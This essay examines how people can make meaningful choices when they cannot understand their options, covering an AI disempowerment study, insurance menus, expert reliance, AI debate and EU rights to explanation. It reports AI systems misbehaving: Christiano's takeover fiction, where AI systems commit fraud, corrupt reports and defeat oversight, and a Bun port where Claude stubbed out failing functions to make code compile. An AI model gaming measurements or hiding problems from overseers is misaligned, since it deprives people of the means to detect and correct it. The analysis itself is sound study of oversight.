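A person can lose a skill without losing any choice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has a satellite receiver. On the paper's view, losing a skill disempowers a person only if she needs it to see her situation accurately, to judge what matters to her, or to act on it. A programmer who never learned the Python library Trio is disempowered in this sense if she has to decide whether an AI assistant's Trio code is safe to use.

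They describe a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland. It might leave her with the right facts but press her into a judgement about nature and jobs that isn't hers. Or she might know what she thinks but let the assistant draft a public comment that doesn't express her view. They count her as disempowered to the extent that any of these happens.

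Sharma and colleagues looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They could seldom tell a person's real values from a transcript, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. Among severe cases, the most common kind was the potential to distort someone's picture of reality, which appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1% of those about software.

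In 0.018% of conversations, users showed signs of having acted against their own values on the assistant's advice. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message the assistant wrote, then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Some of these messages may have been better written than anything the senders would have produced themselves, but better wording would not have resolved their complaint that the messages didn't come from them.

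Signs that people had acted on false beliefs appeared in 0.048% of conversations. Most of these people expressed no regret and kept their false beliefs. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got more approval than average. So a person's satisfaction with a choice, at least soon after she makes it, is poor evidence that the choice was her own.

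These rates are rough. Claude models scored the conversations and came within one level of human raters over 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The true number of harmful cases could be higher, since few people go back to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice. The study also didn't compare these users with people who asked a friend or decided alone, so the rates don't show whether chatbots do more harm than those alternatives. In conversations that users rated, the potential for disempowerment appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but the mix of people who give ratings may have changed.

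### Simpler menus, defaults, advice and teaching

The obvious way to fix a complicated insurance plan is to simplify it. Loewenstein and colleagues worked with the insurer Humana to design a plan with no deductible or coinsurance, only a fixed fee for each service. In a second survey, 413 people made hypothetical medical decisions under this plan and the traditional one. 43% correctly stated what a hospital stay would cost them under the simple plan, compared with 2.2% under the traditional one.

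Yet their decisions barely changed. In one scenario, they had to choose between an unknown skin doctor ten miles away in the plan's network and a recommended one two miles away outside it. Across the scenarios, the simple plan made people only two or three percentage points more likely to take the cheaper option, and not all of these differences were statistically significant. Perhaps they knew the nearer doctor would cost more and were willing to pay. If so, the simple plan made their choices better informed without changing them. But nobody was spending real money, so the survey is limited evidence of what people would do if they had to pay the bill.

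Cutting the number of plans did little either. Bhargava and colleagues gave people far simpler menus in hypothetical choices, and the participants chose much as the employees had. A shorter menu doesn't help someone who doesn't know to compare the extra premium with the most she could save. Li's clock auction did help, because it removed the need for that kind of reasoning.

Sellers can also set their prices to look good in simplified information. Loewenstein and colleagues recall that when Mexico required the firms in its social security system to publish certain fees, the firms lowered those fees and raised others that they didn't have to report. The researchers expected American insurers to do the same with the standard cost examples that a new law required. But in field experiments the researchers also review, simpler information or an easier procedure helped parents choose schools, older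 people choose drug plans and poor families claim tax credits.

Advice helps only if the adviser knows more than the person asking, and many people take insurance advice from relatives who understand insurance no better than they do. Teaching people might help more, but the health insurance surveys didn't test it. In the AI trials, people who used an assistant to explain things often learned from it, which gives some reason to hope that teaching would work.

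A default can do what all these remedies try to do without requiring anyone to learn anything. Most of the employees Bhargava and colleagues studied would have been better off if the firm had put everybody in the single best plan. But it's unclear whether the insurance would then be the employees' own choice. In *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a company that began to enrol new staff in its pension plan automatically. Many more people joined, and a large share of them kept both the savings rate and the fund the company had picked. Few employees had chosen that combination when they had to decide for themselves, so it's hard to believe that so many newcomers happened to want it.

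The company's default probably left many people with more savings, and it also determined how they saved. Someone who looks at the default, sees what she would gain or lose by opting out, and decides to stay has made a choice, unlike the employee who never opened his envelope.

Still, the employee who chose a dominated plan, paying $400 to avoid a possible $250 cost, was wrong about the one difference she cared about, so her choice didn't meet even the minimum standard for a meaningful one. A good default would take very little meaningful choice away from her. Removing the dominated plans would take away even less, because nobody who understood them would want them, and the remaining options would be worth thinking about.

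That defence doesn't apply to choices where people reasonably want different things. An employer can calculate that one deductible is better than another for everyone, but no calculation can show that everyone should prefer the cheaper doctor to the nearer one, or that everyone with a difficult husband should leave him. If an assistant or an official sets a default for such choices, everyone who doesn't object gets a result based on someone else's values.

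### From insurance forms to machines nobody can explain

Each of these remedies relied on someone who understood the problem. Economists worked out which plans were dominated, Humana's staff priced the simple plan, and Li knew the best strategy before he looked for a way to make it obvious. The voters in the city with two housing plans have nobody who understands their problem that well. Someone could still choose a default based on the plans' past results, but couldn't prove it was better in every case, the way anyone can with two deductibles.

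The percentages also don't apply to a world too complex to understand. They describe particular people facing particular forms, mostly with a few hundred dollars at stake and a chance to choose again the next year. Many of those people could have learned what they needed in an afternoon if they had thought it worth the trouble, so their mistakes are weak evidence of what people do when no amount of study would help.

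People wouldn't necessarily choose worse in a stranger world. Part of the trouble with insurance is that nearly everyone thinks they know what a deductible is, even those who don't. Someone who knew that nobody could explain how her implant worked might be more careful, and ask for a trial period or a way to have it removed. Sellers also profit from confusing their customers, while a machine that designed a city's taxes might have no motive to confuse anyone.

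Learning from a bad choice would probably be harder in a world too complex to understand. An employee in a dominated plan never sees the bill she would have had under the other plan, so a year's experience doesn't reveal her mistake, but an economist can show it to her with a few lines of arithmetic. If she had chosen between two implants that no one can explain, nobody could tell her how she would have done with the other one, and she would have to rely on the records of other patients.

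## Relying on experts, markets and results instead of understanding

Most people already rely on things they can't explain, and it usually serves them well. An airline passenger can't inspect the engines, and a diabetic can't test the insulin she injects, yet it would be strange to deny that either has made a meaningful choice. These cases are a serious problem for step 3 of the argument, the claim that nothing makes up for a lack of understanding.

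The mathematician Alfred North Whitehead argued in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911) that civilisation advances by adding to the "operations which we can perform without thinking about them". He was defending algebraic notation, which lets someone solve 3*x* + 7 = 22 by subtracting 7 and dividing by 3 without asking what either step means, so she can concentrate on deciding which equation to solve. But somebody had to understand these operations before others could learn to use them without thinking, and a student who gets a strange answer can still ask why a step is allowed.

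Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) describes how an economy uses facts that no single mind holds. If a tin mine closes or a manufacturer finds a new use for tin, the price rises and buyers start to use less of it. Hayek points out that they don't need to know which happened. A planner who wanted the same result would have to collect facts from thousands of people, and some of those facts, such as which ship is about to sail half empty, would be out of date by the time they reached him.

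Someone understands each part of this process, even though nobody understands the whole. The mine's owner knows why it closed, and a can maker knows how much tin she can do without. So prices show that people can manage without anyone understanding the whole, but not that they can manage when nobody understands the parts either.

A price also helps people answer only some what-if questions. A can maker who is thinking of switching to aluminium needs to know whether tin will stay expensive. Tin may be cheap again in a month if the mine has flooded, but it won't be if the ore has run out, and today's price could be the same in both cases. The price of tin for delivery next year would help her, provided that some of the people trading it know what happened at the mine.

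The philosopher John Hardwig defends relying on experts in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He describes a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the whole experiment alone. If knowing the result requires having all the evidence oneself, none of them knows it. Hardwig argues instead that a person can have good reason to believe something because she has good reason to think somebody else has the evidence. He concludes that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself.

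### What makes reliance reasonable

The reasons Hardwig describes form a chain. A patient trusts her doctor, who trusts a journal, whose editors trust the people who ran the trial. Ordinarily the chain ends with people who understand the matter well enough to predict what would happen if conditions changed. For example, when pharmacologists found that grapefruit juice interferes with certain drugs, they could work out which other drugs were likely to have the same problem and warn patients who knew nothing about it.

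Several sources are better than one if they are independent. Suppose three advisers are each right 90% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three are wrong in only 0.1% of cases, and the majority is right in 97.2%. If all three got their opinion from the same textbook, they are all wrong in 10% of cases, and the second and third add nothing. Many investors had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when they relied on a few rating agencies whose models all underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the United States at once.

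People also have to be able to detect errors. A restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning soon loses them, but drivers used leaded petrol for decades because they could not see that it was harming children. Dissatisfied people also need recourse, such as seeing another doctor, getting a refund or going to court. Recourse protects them directly and gives experts a reason to take care even with people who will never check their work.

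These conditions can partly substitute for one another. A shopper who can return a kettle within a month hardly needs an independent opinion of it. Weber's streetcar passenger needs very little beyond a streetcar that runs regularly, since a breakdown only makes him late.

### When nobody understands

People have relied before on things whose workings nobody understood. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but nobody could explain how it relieves pain until John Vane did in 1971. In the meantime, millions of people took it and could tell that their headaches went away. But a rare harm is much harder to notice than a common benefit, and doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for most of the 20th century before studies around 1980 linked it to a rare and often fatal illness.

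In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepts that people already live this way. He says he couldn't explain what goes on in an Amazon warehouse and simply trusts that someone had reasons for it. He doesn't think it is inherently bad if only AI systems understand some things, but the less people understand of an AI's decisions, the more they have to train it based on how those decisions turn out and use other AI systems to monitor it.

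He described the resulting dilemma on a podcast from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours (2018). An AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with an argument about physics that no person can follow. The physicists can approve the design and see whether it works, or they can refuse because they don't understand it. If they always refuse for that reason, they permanently give up many things the AI could have done for them.

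Approval looks attractive for an accelerator because if the machine produces no collisions, everyone will know, and the main loss will be money. The physicists could also build a small version first. They might be much less willing to approve a drug or a power grid in the same way, since the failures could be slow, hidden or deadly.

Good results are also weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose a machine has passed *n* trials without a failure, and each trial has the same unknown chance *p* of going wrong. The probability of this record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A common rule is to reject any value of *p* that would make the record less than 5% likely. When *n* is large, the highest value the rule does not reject is about 3/*n*, so after 300 successful trials the machine might still fail once in 100 uses. Ruling out failure rates above one in a million takes about three million successful trials. If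 the housing plan in the woman's city has worked in two other cities, the same rule allows a failure rate of up to about 78%.

The calculation assumes that the next use will be like the trials. A thousand successful runs of the accelerator might not show whether doubling the beam's energy would be dangerous.

### From good designs to meaningless alarms

*Another (outer) alignment failure story* (Christiano, 2021) is fiction about an automated economy in which people increasingly judge by results. "Outer" refers to the problem that the goal people train an AI to pursue may differ from what they want.

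At first, people can still judge the plans of AI systems that run factories, write code and invest money. A factory owner can train a system to produce designs that look good to human engineers, because the engineers have some idea of what makes a design good.

Then the designs become too complicated for people to see why one robot is better than another, and investments rest on forecasts that nobody can evaluate. So people look at results. Companies pay their shareholders, customers like the products, and savings account balances go up.

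Some of the results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out only when he tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. In a war game, the defending drones let the enemy capture a city while they corrupt the messages coming out of it, so that everything seems fine.

People fix these faults without understanding the machines. They penalise an adviser whose gains later prove fraudulent, and they watch the city by satellite as well as listening to its messages. Each fix works because somebody found out what had really happened and thought of a measurement that would have revealed it.

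In the next stage, people stop understanding the measurements. When drones begin to threaten cities, AI systems build and maintain the defences, with many more cameras and complicated bookkeeping to trace each attack to somebody who can pay for it. People know they are fairly safe, but not why. They can tell that treaties between states more or less work because nobody is dying, but nobody can say what the treaties do. An official who wants to know whether a factory makes household goods or weapons has to ask another AI, whose training has rewarded it for keeping trouble out of the reports. A year with no reported trouble might now mean that nothing is wrong or that the reports are unreliable, and people have no independent way to find out which.

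People still have watchdogs. For a while, these can explain in terms people understand why some development is dangerous, and people act on the warnings. Later, people can't tell true warnings from false ones. Some AI auditors report no problem. Others, trained to be more suspicious, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way anyone would understand. Inspectors who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components and can't tell what they are for.

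An alarm is informative only if it is more likely to sound when something is wrong. Suppose 1% of factories are dangerous, and an auditor raises the alarm at 90% of those and at 10% of the rest. A factory that sets off the alarm then has about an 8% chance of being dangerous (0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099)), which may well justify a visit. If the auditor raises the alarm at every factory, the chance stays at 1%. An auditor that never raises it is just as useless, and so is using both of these auditors together.

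In the end, the systems for detecting problems fail without any report showing it, and people are dead or powerless. One reader asked why no AI inspector would gain by exposing the plot. Christiano answered that exposing it would work if an inspector could make the danger comprehensible, since people would train some systems to explain risks to them. His story depends on a plan whose faults people can't recognise even after someone has pointed them all out. This is a much stronger assumption than that people can't follow the machines' reasoning unaided, and a reader who rejects it can accept the earlier stages without accepting the ending.

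Christiano doesn't offer the story as a forecast. In it, the technical problem is harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he guesses that the story is at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. The events take about three years, which feels a bit fast to him. He thinks a much slower change would be significantly less scary, because people would have time to solve the problems. He also leaves out the huge amount of work that people and AI systems would be doing on those problems.

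He also doubts that a real society would be so competent and unified. He thinks AI systems might openly commit fraud and theft long before anyone built such elaborate safeguards. People would at least know that something was wrong, but in his version they also lose the means to correct it.

### Code that nobody has time to read

Software companies have begun to judge by results. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The count covers lines merged for production use and excludes the scripts and experiments that company leaders included when they cited 90% or more. The figure comes from Anthropic itself, which sells Claude.

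Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. But in the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and human review has become a bottleneck. An automated Claude reviewer now also reads proposed changes. Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the Claude website. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Other employees might not say the same, but this is what one would expect when people direct far more work than they can follow.

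*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes in detail how someone can check such work. Bun is a popular tool for running JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, who now works at Anthropic, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust because Rust's compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite the 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, but the port took 11 days with a pre-release Claude model.

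At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. A person who reviews 500 lines an hour would need about 156 hours to read one hour of that output. Sumner read samples throughout, but most of the assurance had to come from elsewhere.

He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in Zig should translate into Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. At least two other instances of Claude then checked each change for faults without seeing the reasoning behind it. One bug they caught, which the compiler had missed, would have made the program free the same memory twice. Finally, the new version had to pass Bun's existing test suite, which makes about a million checks and works regardless of the language Bun is written in.

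At one point Sumner set out to get all the code to compile, and Claude did this partly by replacing functions that contained errors with empty ones. It also began adding long comments to justify its workarounds. Like the adviser with the Ponzi scheme, Claude had produced the result that someone was measuring but not the one he wanted. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and within a few hours the behaviour had stopped.

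By May 14 the tests passed on all six platforms Sumner lists. In July the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's programming tool and concluded that the new Bun was apparently running on millions of devices.

Sumner had good grounds for relying on code he hadn't read. He wrote the first version of Bun, so he knew what it was supposed to do, and the new code copied the old code's structure. Any programmer could study the code, and users who had trouble could go back to an earlier version. The reviewers were probably less independent than two human colleagues would have been, since copies of one model may have the same blind spots, but the tests existed before the port and didn't depend on Claude's opinion.

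Much of that would be missing if an AI wrote a program to do something new. There would be no old version to compare it with, and somebody would have to choose the tests. If the AI wrote the tests too, people would be closer to the stage of Christiano's story in which they no longer understand the measurements.

### Advisers wiser than anyone they advise

A person who can't understand her options might consult an AI that can. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has examined what it means to defer to minds that know far more than people do. He imagines about ten million enhanced digital minds, each occupying a 50-floor building full of computers, that spend 1,000 years trying to understand the world.

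In what Carlsmith calls concrete deference, people expect such minds to have better answers to today's questions, such as which drugs would work against a cancer or how a minimum wage affects unemployment. In sublime deference, people accept that these minds think about things for which nobody today has the concepts, and that they may have dropped many of today's questions. Someone in 1500, for example, might have expected us to have discovered the best exorcism techniques by now. Carlsmith thinks people should defer in both ways, though he expects many present concepts to survive.

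Concrete deference fits Hardwig's account well. The woman with failing kidneys can ask whether she would still need dialysis in five years, and what would happen if she had the implant removed after one year. If the adviser is reliable, its answers give her reasons she can weigh against her others. She still doesn't understand the implant, but she knows the consequences she cares about, which is all that most patients know. Her remaining difficulty is thinking of the right questions, which a good adviser would also help with.

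Sublime advice is sometimes just as usable. Suppose a family in 1500 asks a visitor from our time to drive out the demon that throws their son to the ground. The visitor gives the son an epilepsy drug and says there was no demon. The family can reject this explanation and still choose well, because they wanted the fits to stop and can see whether they do.

Suppose they want above all to save the boy's soul, and the visitor tells them that this aim also rests on a mistake. They then have no result by which to judge his advice. If they follow it, they do so because he knows more than they do, and they would have had the same reason to follow the opposite advice if he had given it. They have grounds for choosing him as their adviser, but nothing they understand favours the option he recommends. The worry about incomprehension is strongest here, because the advice changes what counts as success.

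Even concrete advice is useful only if people can tell which advisers are reliable. A track record helps with questions that soon have a visible answer. For proposals like the accelerator, Christiano discussed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, one defending the design and the other attacking it. If the critic can choose among ten objections at each of six exchanges, there are a million possible lines of attack, but the judge has to hear only one. Since the critic picks that line, if it loses, the other lines would probably have failed too.

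Christiano's main doubt was whether debate favours the true answer or the one that is easier to defend. He asked his listeners to picture someone who knows no calculus judging a dispute between two quantum physicists. He could imagine it working but found it intimidating. He suggested testing the idea on human experts. Debate also fails if both systems miss the same flaw, or if both benefit from not mentioning it.

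### When delegation is itself a meaningful choice

A woman who lets an AI manage her savings doesn't choose the shares it buys, but her decision to use it can still be meaningful. For that, she has to understand what it is meant to achieve and be able to notice if it fails and stop using it. She also needs a reason to prefer it to the alternatives, and its record might give her one.

Understanding a retirement saver's aim takes more than reading the balance on her statement. She wants money she can spend when she is 70, and a Ponzi scheme can raise her balance without providing any. She doesn't need to detect such a failure herself, as long as someone independent of her investment manager would detect it and tell her.

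The failure must also appear in time. Suppose it takes time *D* to appear, withdrawing takes time *R*, and the harm becomes permanent after time *L*. The right to withdraw protects her only if *D* + *R* is less than *L*. If the faults of a kidney implant appear within a year, surgeons need a month to remove it, and the damage becomes permanent after two years, she can try it and change her mind. If the faults take three years to appear, a promise to remove it on request would do little to protect her, because the damage would already be permanent.

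A right to withdraw can lose its value without anyone taking it away. In Christiano's story, people remain able to shut down the automated economy for quite some time, but any country that did so alone would become militarily irrelevant. AI companies now face a milder form of the same problem. Anthropic writes that a pause by one lab would accomplish much less than a joint one. It expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers did and there were a way to verify that they had. Anthropic asks only that the world have the option of an industry-wide pause, although Nolan (2026), in Fortune, describes the company as urging one.

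The woman's implant meets these standards better than her city's housing plan does. She knows what the implant is for, and an ordinary blood test that doctors understand will show whether it is cleaning her blood. If the clinic keeps its dialysis machines and can remove the implant before a fault does lasting damage, she can meaningfully delegate the rest, and step 3 is false in her case. The housing plan has a vaguer aim, because "done well" might mean lower rents, more homes or happier residents. Its effects may take ten years to appear, and by then the city will have pulled down the old buildings. Unless the voters can agree on what would count as failure and try the plan in one district first, its good record elsewhere is much weaker evidence for them than the blood test is for her.

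## Explaining decisions to the people they affect

A blood test can show the kidney patient whether her implant is working, even though nobody can explain how it works. A woman whose loan application fails can't judge the lender's computer that way, because the only result she sees is the refusal. To decide what to do next, she needs to know whether the lender made a mistake and, if not, what she could change, and she might learn both from an explanation.

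### Why institutions might owe people explanations

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from Josef K. in Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The police arrest him without saying why, and a year later the authorities execute him. He never learns what the rules are, so he can neither avoid this by obeying them nor contest the charge. Vredenburgh compares him to teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs after a secret and complicated model scored their performance, and who could find nobody to explain the scores.

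She follows the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in treating rights as limits on what decision-makers may do. To justify such a limit, she has to show that it protects something important, that nothing else would protect it as well, and that nobody could reasonably reject the cost. Her argument has four premises:

1. People have a weighty interest in informed self-advocacy within powerful institutions they can't avoid.
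2. Opacity threatens that interest.
3. People need explanations to protect it, and other information isn't enough.
4. Institutions can provide the explanations at a tolerable cost.

Informed self-advocacy is the ability to tell decision-makers what you want the rules to be, adjust your conduct to the rules, and get mistakes corrected. Adjusting your conduct depends partly on being able to get mistakes corrected, because it makes little sense to spend four years qualifying for a job if a clerical error could bar you from it and nobody would fix it. Vredenburgh counts an institution as unavoidable if it coerces people or if it distributes something they can hardly do without, such as credit.

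The third premise is the least obvious, because evidence of unfairness might seem to be enough. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm, who had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for a series of low-skill jobs that used personality tests, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, filed a discrimination complaint based on that. Vredenburgh points out, though, that most people in Behm's position wouldn't have known that the score was grounds for a complaint. Someone who loses a job offer over her credit score is also unlikely to know that the employer is using it to measure trustworthiness, or that it measures trustworthiness badly.

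So she asks for explanations in terms of rules. To object to a rule, people need to know what it is and the main reasons for it. To plan by it, they need to know the rule and what generally causes the outcome it rewards. They don't usually need the full history of their own case. Her example is an Australian scheme that looked for overpaid welfare benefits by spreading each person's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Suppose a fruit picker earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. The method counts this as $500 every fortnight, so the benefits he properly claimed while out of work look like fraud. Once campaigners publicised the method, people like him could see the mistake without anyone examining their files.

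The fourth premise faces a dilemma because general explanations are cheap but may not help a particular person, while personal ones could cost institutions too much. Vredenburgh would require general explanations and give people free access to experts who can apply them. When Indiana automated its welfare applications, people got notices saying "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker they could call to ask which signature was missing. She would restore the caseworker, though she accepts that AI could do some of this work when less is at stake.

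This seems right about ordinary bureaucracies, where the caseworker can find out which signature is missing. When an opaque model makes the decision, the caseworker may not be able to find out the reason for it either.

### One refused loan, three explanations

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this small model:

*z* = 1.5 + 0.04 × income − 3 × (debt ÷ income) + 0.1 × years in job − 0.6 × late payments

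Income and debt are in thousands of euros, and only late payments from the past two years count. The estimated chance of repayment is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), and the lender approves anyone whose *z* is at least 1.5, a chance of about 82%. The applicant earns €30,000, owes €12,000, has been in her job for two years and recently paid one bill late. Her *z* is 1.5 + 1.2 − 1.2 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 1.1, a chance of about 75%, so the lender refuses her.

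| What the lender tells her | What it helps her do | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | With five numbers, work out any change for herself. With a million, hand them to an expert | With a million, almost anything without help |
| The factors that weighed most: debt and a late payment | Dispute a wrong entry, and see which way to move | How far she has to move |
| The smallest change: owing €4,000 less | Aim at a definite target, or decide it isn't worth it | What other changes would work, and how they combine |

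For this model, the complete list of weights is the best of the three explanations because anyone with a calculator can use it to answer any what-if question about the lender's decision. A real model might have thousands or millions of weights. The list would then be useless to the applicant, but an expert with the right software could still use it to test whether the lender treats men and women differently when their finances are the same.

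The second explanation resembles what American credit law requires, since creditors there must give the "principal reasons" for a refusal, as Vredenburgh notes. If the applicant has never paid a bill late, she now knows what to dispute. If the late-payment entry is correct, she knows she should reduce her debt, but paying off €1,000 would raise her score only to 1.2, and she would be refused again.

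The order of the factors also depends on whom the lender compares her with. Suppose successful applicants owe an average of 20% of their income and have an average of 0.2 late payments. She loses 0.6 points for her debt and 0.48 for her late payment compared with them. If the averages for all applicants are 35% and 0.4, she loses 0.15 points for her debt and 0.36 for her late payment compared with that group. Her main problem changes from debt to late payment, even though the model and her finances stay the same.

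The third explanation gives her a target, but which change is smallest depends on how someone compares euros with years. One fewer late payment, four more years in her job, or about €5,400 more income would also have got her the loan. A lender that mentions only the debt chooses which of these she will think about. If she pays off €200 a month, she would qualify after 15 months rather than the 20 she might expect, because her additional time in the job also counts. If the lender replaces its model after a year, she may reach the target and still be refused.

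None of the three explanations justifies the lender's rule. To argue that counting years in a job is unfair to people who took time off to look after children, she needs to know what the lender thinks those years show.

Still, the third explanation has the advantage that the lender can find it even if nobody understands how the model works, by rerunning the model with different numbers. This is possible because the model's output determines whether the applicant gets the loan. Rerunning the software that designed the kidney implant would show what else it might have designed, but not what would happen to the patient if surgeons took the implant out.

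### Explanations made up afterwards

Vredenburgh argues that institutions can honor a right to explanation without having to use simpler, less accurate models, because they can let a complicated model decide and use simpler rules to explain its decisions. Computer scientists can train a second, simple model to imitate the complicated one, and test whether the two agree on new cases.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against using a simple model to explain a complicated one's decisions. If the two models always agreed, the simple one could replace the complicated one. When they disagree, the simple model's explanation is wrong. Even when they agree, they may reach the same decision for different reasons.

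With loans, the errors of the simple model used to explain decisions could easily fall on borderline applicants, for whom a small change would alter the outcome. If the simple model disagrees with the real one on 50 of 1,000 applications, and all 50 are among the 100 closest to the threshold, it predicts the real model's decisions for those 100 people no better than a coin toss.

Boris Babic and colleagues made a similar complaint about medicine in *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (2021). They argued that a rationale produced after the fact gives doctors "ersatz understanding", because it may not be why the system reached its answer. An institution could exploit this, and Vredenburgh herself acknowledges that a misleading explanation could give people an illusion of understanding and make unfairness easier.

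I think this is the most serious problem with her proposal, but it affects some kinds of explanation more than others. If the lender reruns the real model with €4,000 less debt and the model approves the loan, the what-if statement is true of the real model. The objection does apply to factor rankings and simplified rules that come from an imitation of that model.

Rudin's solution is to use models that people can follow in the first place. She argues that this doesn't usually reduce accuracy when the data consist of meaningful facts such as age, income and past payments. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition to explain opaque models of home-equity loans, and her team entered a model that needed no separate explanation and was about as accurate as the opaque ones. This is good for loan applicants, but the approach is less helpful for images or text, where the raw inputs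 are millions of pixels or words.

Babic and colleagues concluded instead that regulators should care less about explanations and more about careful testing of whether medical AI is safe and effective. This is sensible for an implant, and it follows from the earlier defence of judging by results. Testing helps the loan applicant less, because a lender can show that 82% of a group repaid without showing her whether it recorded her debts correctly.

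For the remaining cases, Vredenburgh's standard depends on what is at stake. If an institution imposes serious harms or controls things people are entitled to, she would forbid procedures too opaque for people to work out how to comply. If it distributes benefits, as employers distribute jobs, she would accept vaguer explanations as long as all candidates are equally well placed to use them.

### Gaming the rules

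People who know a rule may satisfy it without doing what it was meant to encourage. The loan applicant could borrow €4,000 from her brother, pay off her bank debt, and not disclose his loan. Her score would rise to 1.5, but she would be no more likely to repay.

Vredenburgh discusses universities that climb a ranking by building gyms, because the ranking uses recreational facilities as a sign of student welfare. She proposes telling people what causes the outcome the institution wants, so that they work on that. This would help an honest applicant who wants to become a safer borrower, but it wouldn't stop the applicant with the brother, because she can work out for herself which figures the lender checks.

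Secrecy stops some gaming of the system, but it also keeps honest people from improving their position. A reasonable compromise is to keep the details of fraud checks secret and explain the rest. The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction, as its list of high-risk systems includes credit scoring but excludes systems for detecting financial fraud.

### Do people ask more of machines than of each other?

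The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that critics of AI often hold it to an unrealistically high standard. People accept a judge's explanation of her decision in terms of her beliefs and aims, without asking for a record of her brain activity, even though psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they did something. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should generally be enough for decisions made by machines.

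Vredenburgh can accept most of this, because her argument isn't specifically about machines. She also wants human officials, like those in Kafka, to explain themselves. She adds that an algorithm may be easier to explain than a committee, in which case it would be odd to require less explanation of algorithms.

There are also reasons to treat a loan officer's judgment and a score differently. An applicant can ask a loan officer a follow-up question, and she has a lifetime of practice guessing how people think. She can also try another bank if one officer has a strange prejudice, but if every bank buys the same score, she will meet the same mistake everywhere, so it matters more that somebody can find it.

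*No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, no such right exists. The rights it argues against include a right to have a particular bureaucratic decision explained. Even if the paper is correct, explanations could still help people choose. A bank might have no duty to tell the applicant about the €4,000, but telling her would help her plan.

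### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22(1) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and affect them significantly, with some exceptions. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether that amounts to a right to an explanation, as *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* recounts.

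The Court of Justice of the European Union has since settled much of this. In 2023 it held that an agency's credit score is an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone, according to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Otherwise the company could deny calculating the score while the agency denied making the decision.

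The second case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. The agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit automatically. Her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so the reason for the refusal was unclear.

In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation that would let her understand and challenge the decision (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The agency must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz-notizen, *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). If it thinks this would reveal a trade secret, it must take the matter to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides (MLex, *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court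 says*, 2025).

The CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) bears directly on the three explanations of the refused loan. The Court said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, but suggested that telling a person how far different data about her would have led to a different result might be. So a lender can't meet its duty by disclosing its model's million weights, but the third explanation has a good chance of passing. Lenders whose explanations come from a second model that only imitates the first should also worry about the phrase "actually applied".

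Article 86 of the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, adds a right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and she must consider it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also rest on the output of a system from the Act's Annex III, which lists high-risk uses such as credit scoring and hiring, though Article 86 excludes systems for critical infrastructure. The right applies even when a human official made the final decision, so it covers some cases that the GDPR doesn't. It applies only where other European law doesn't already give the same right.

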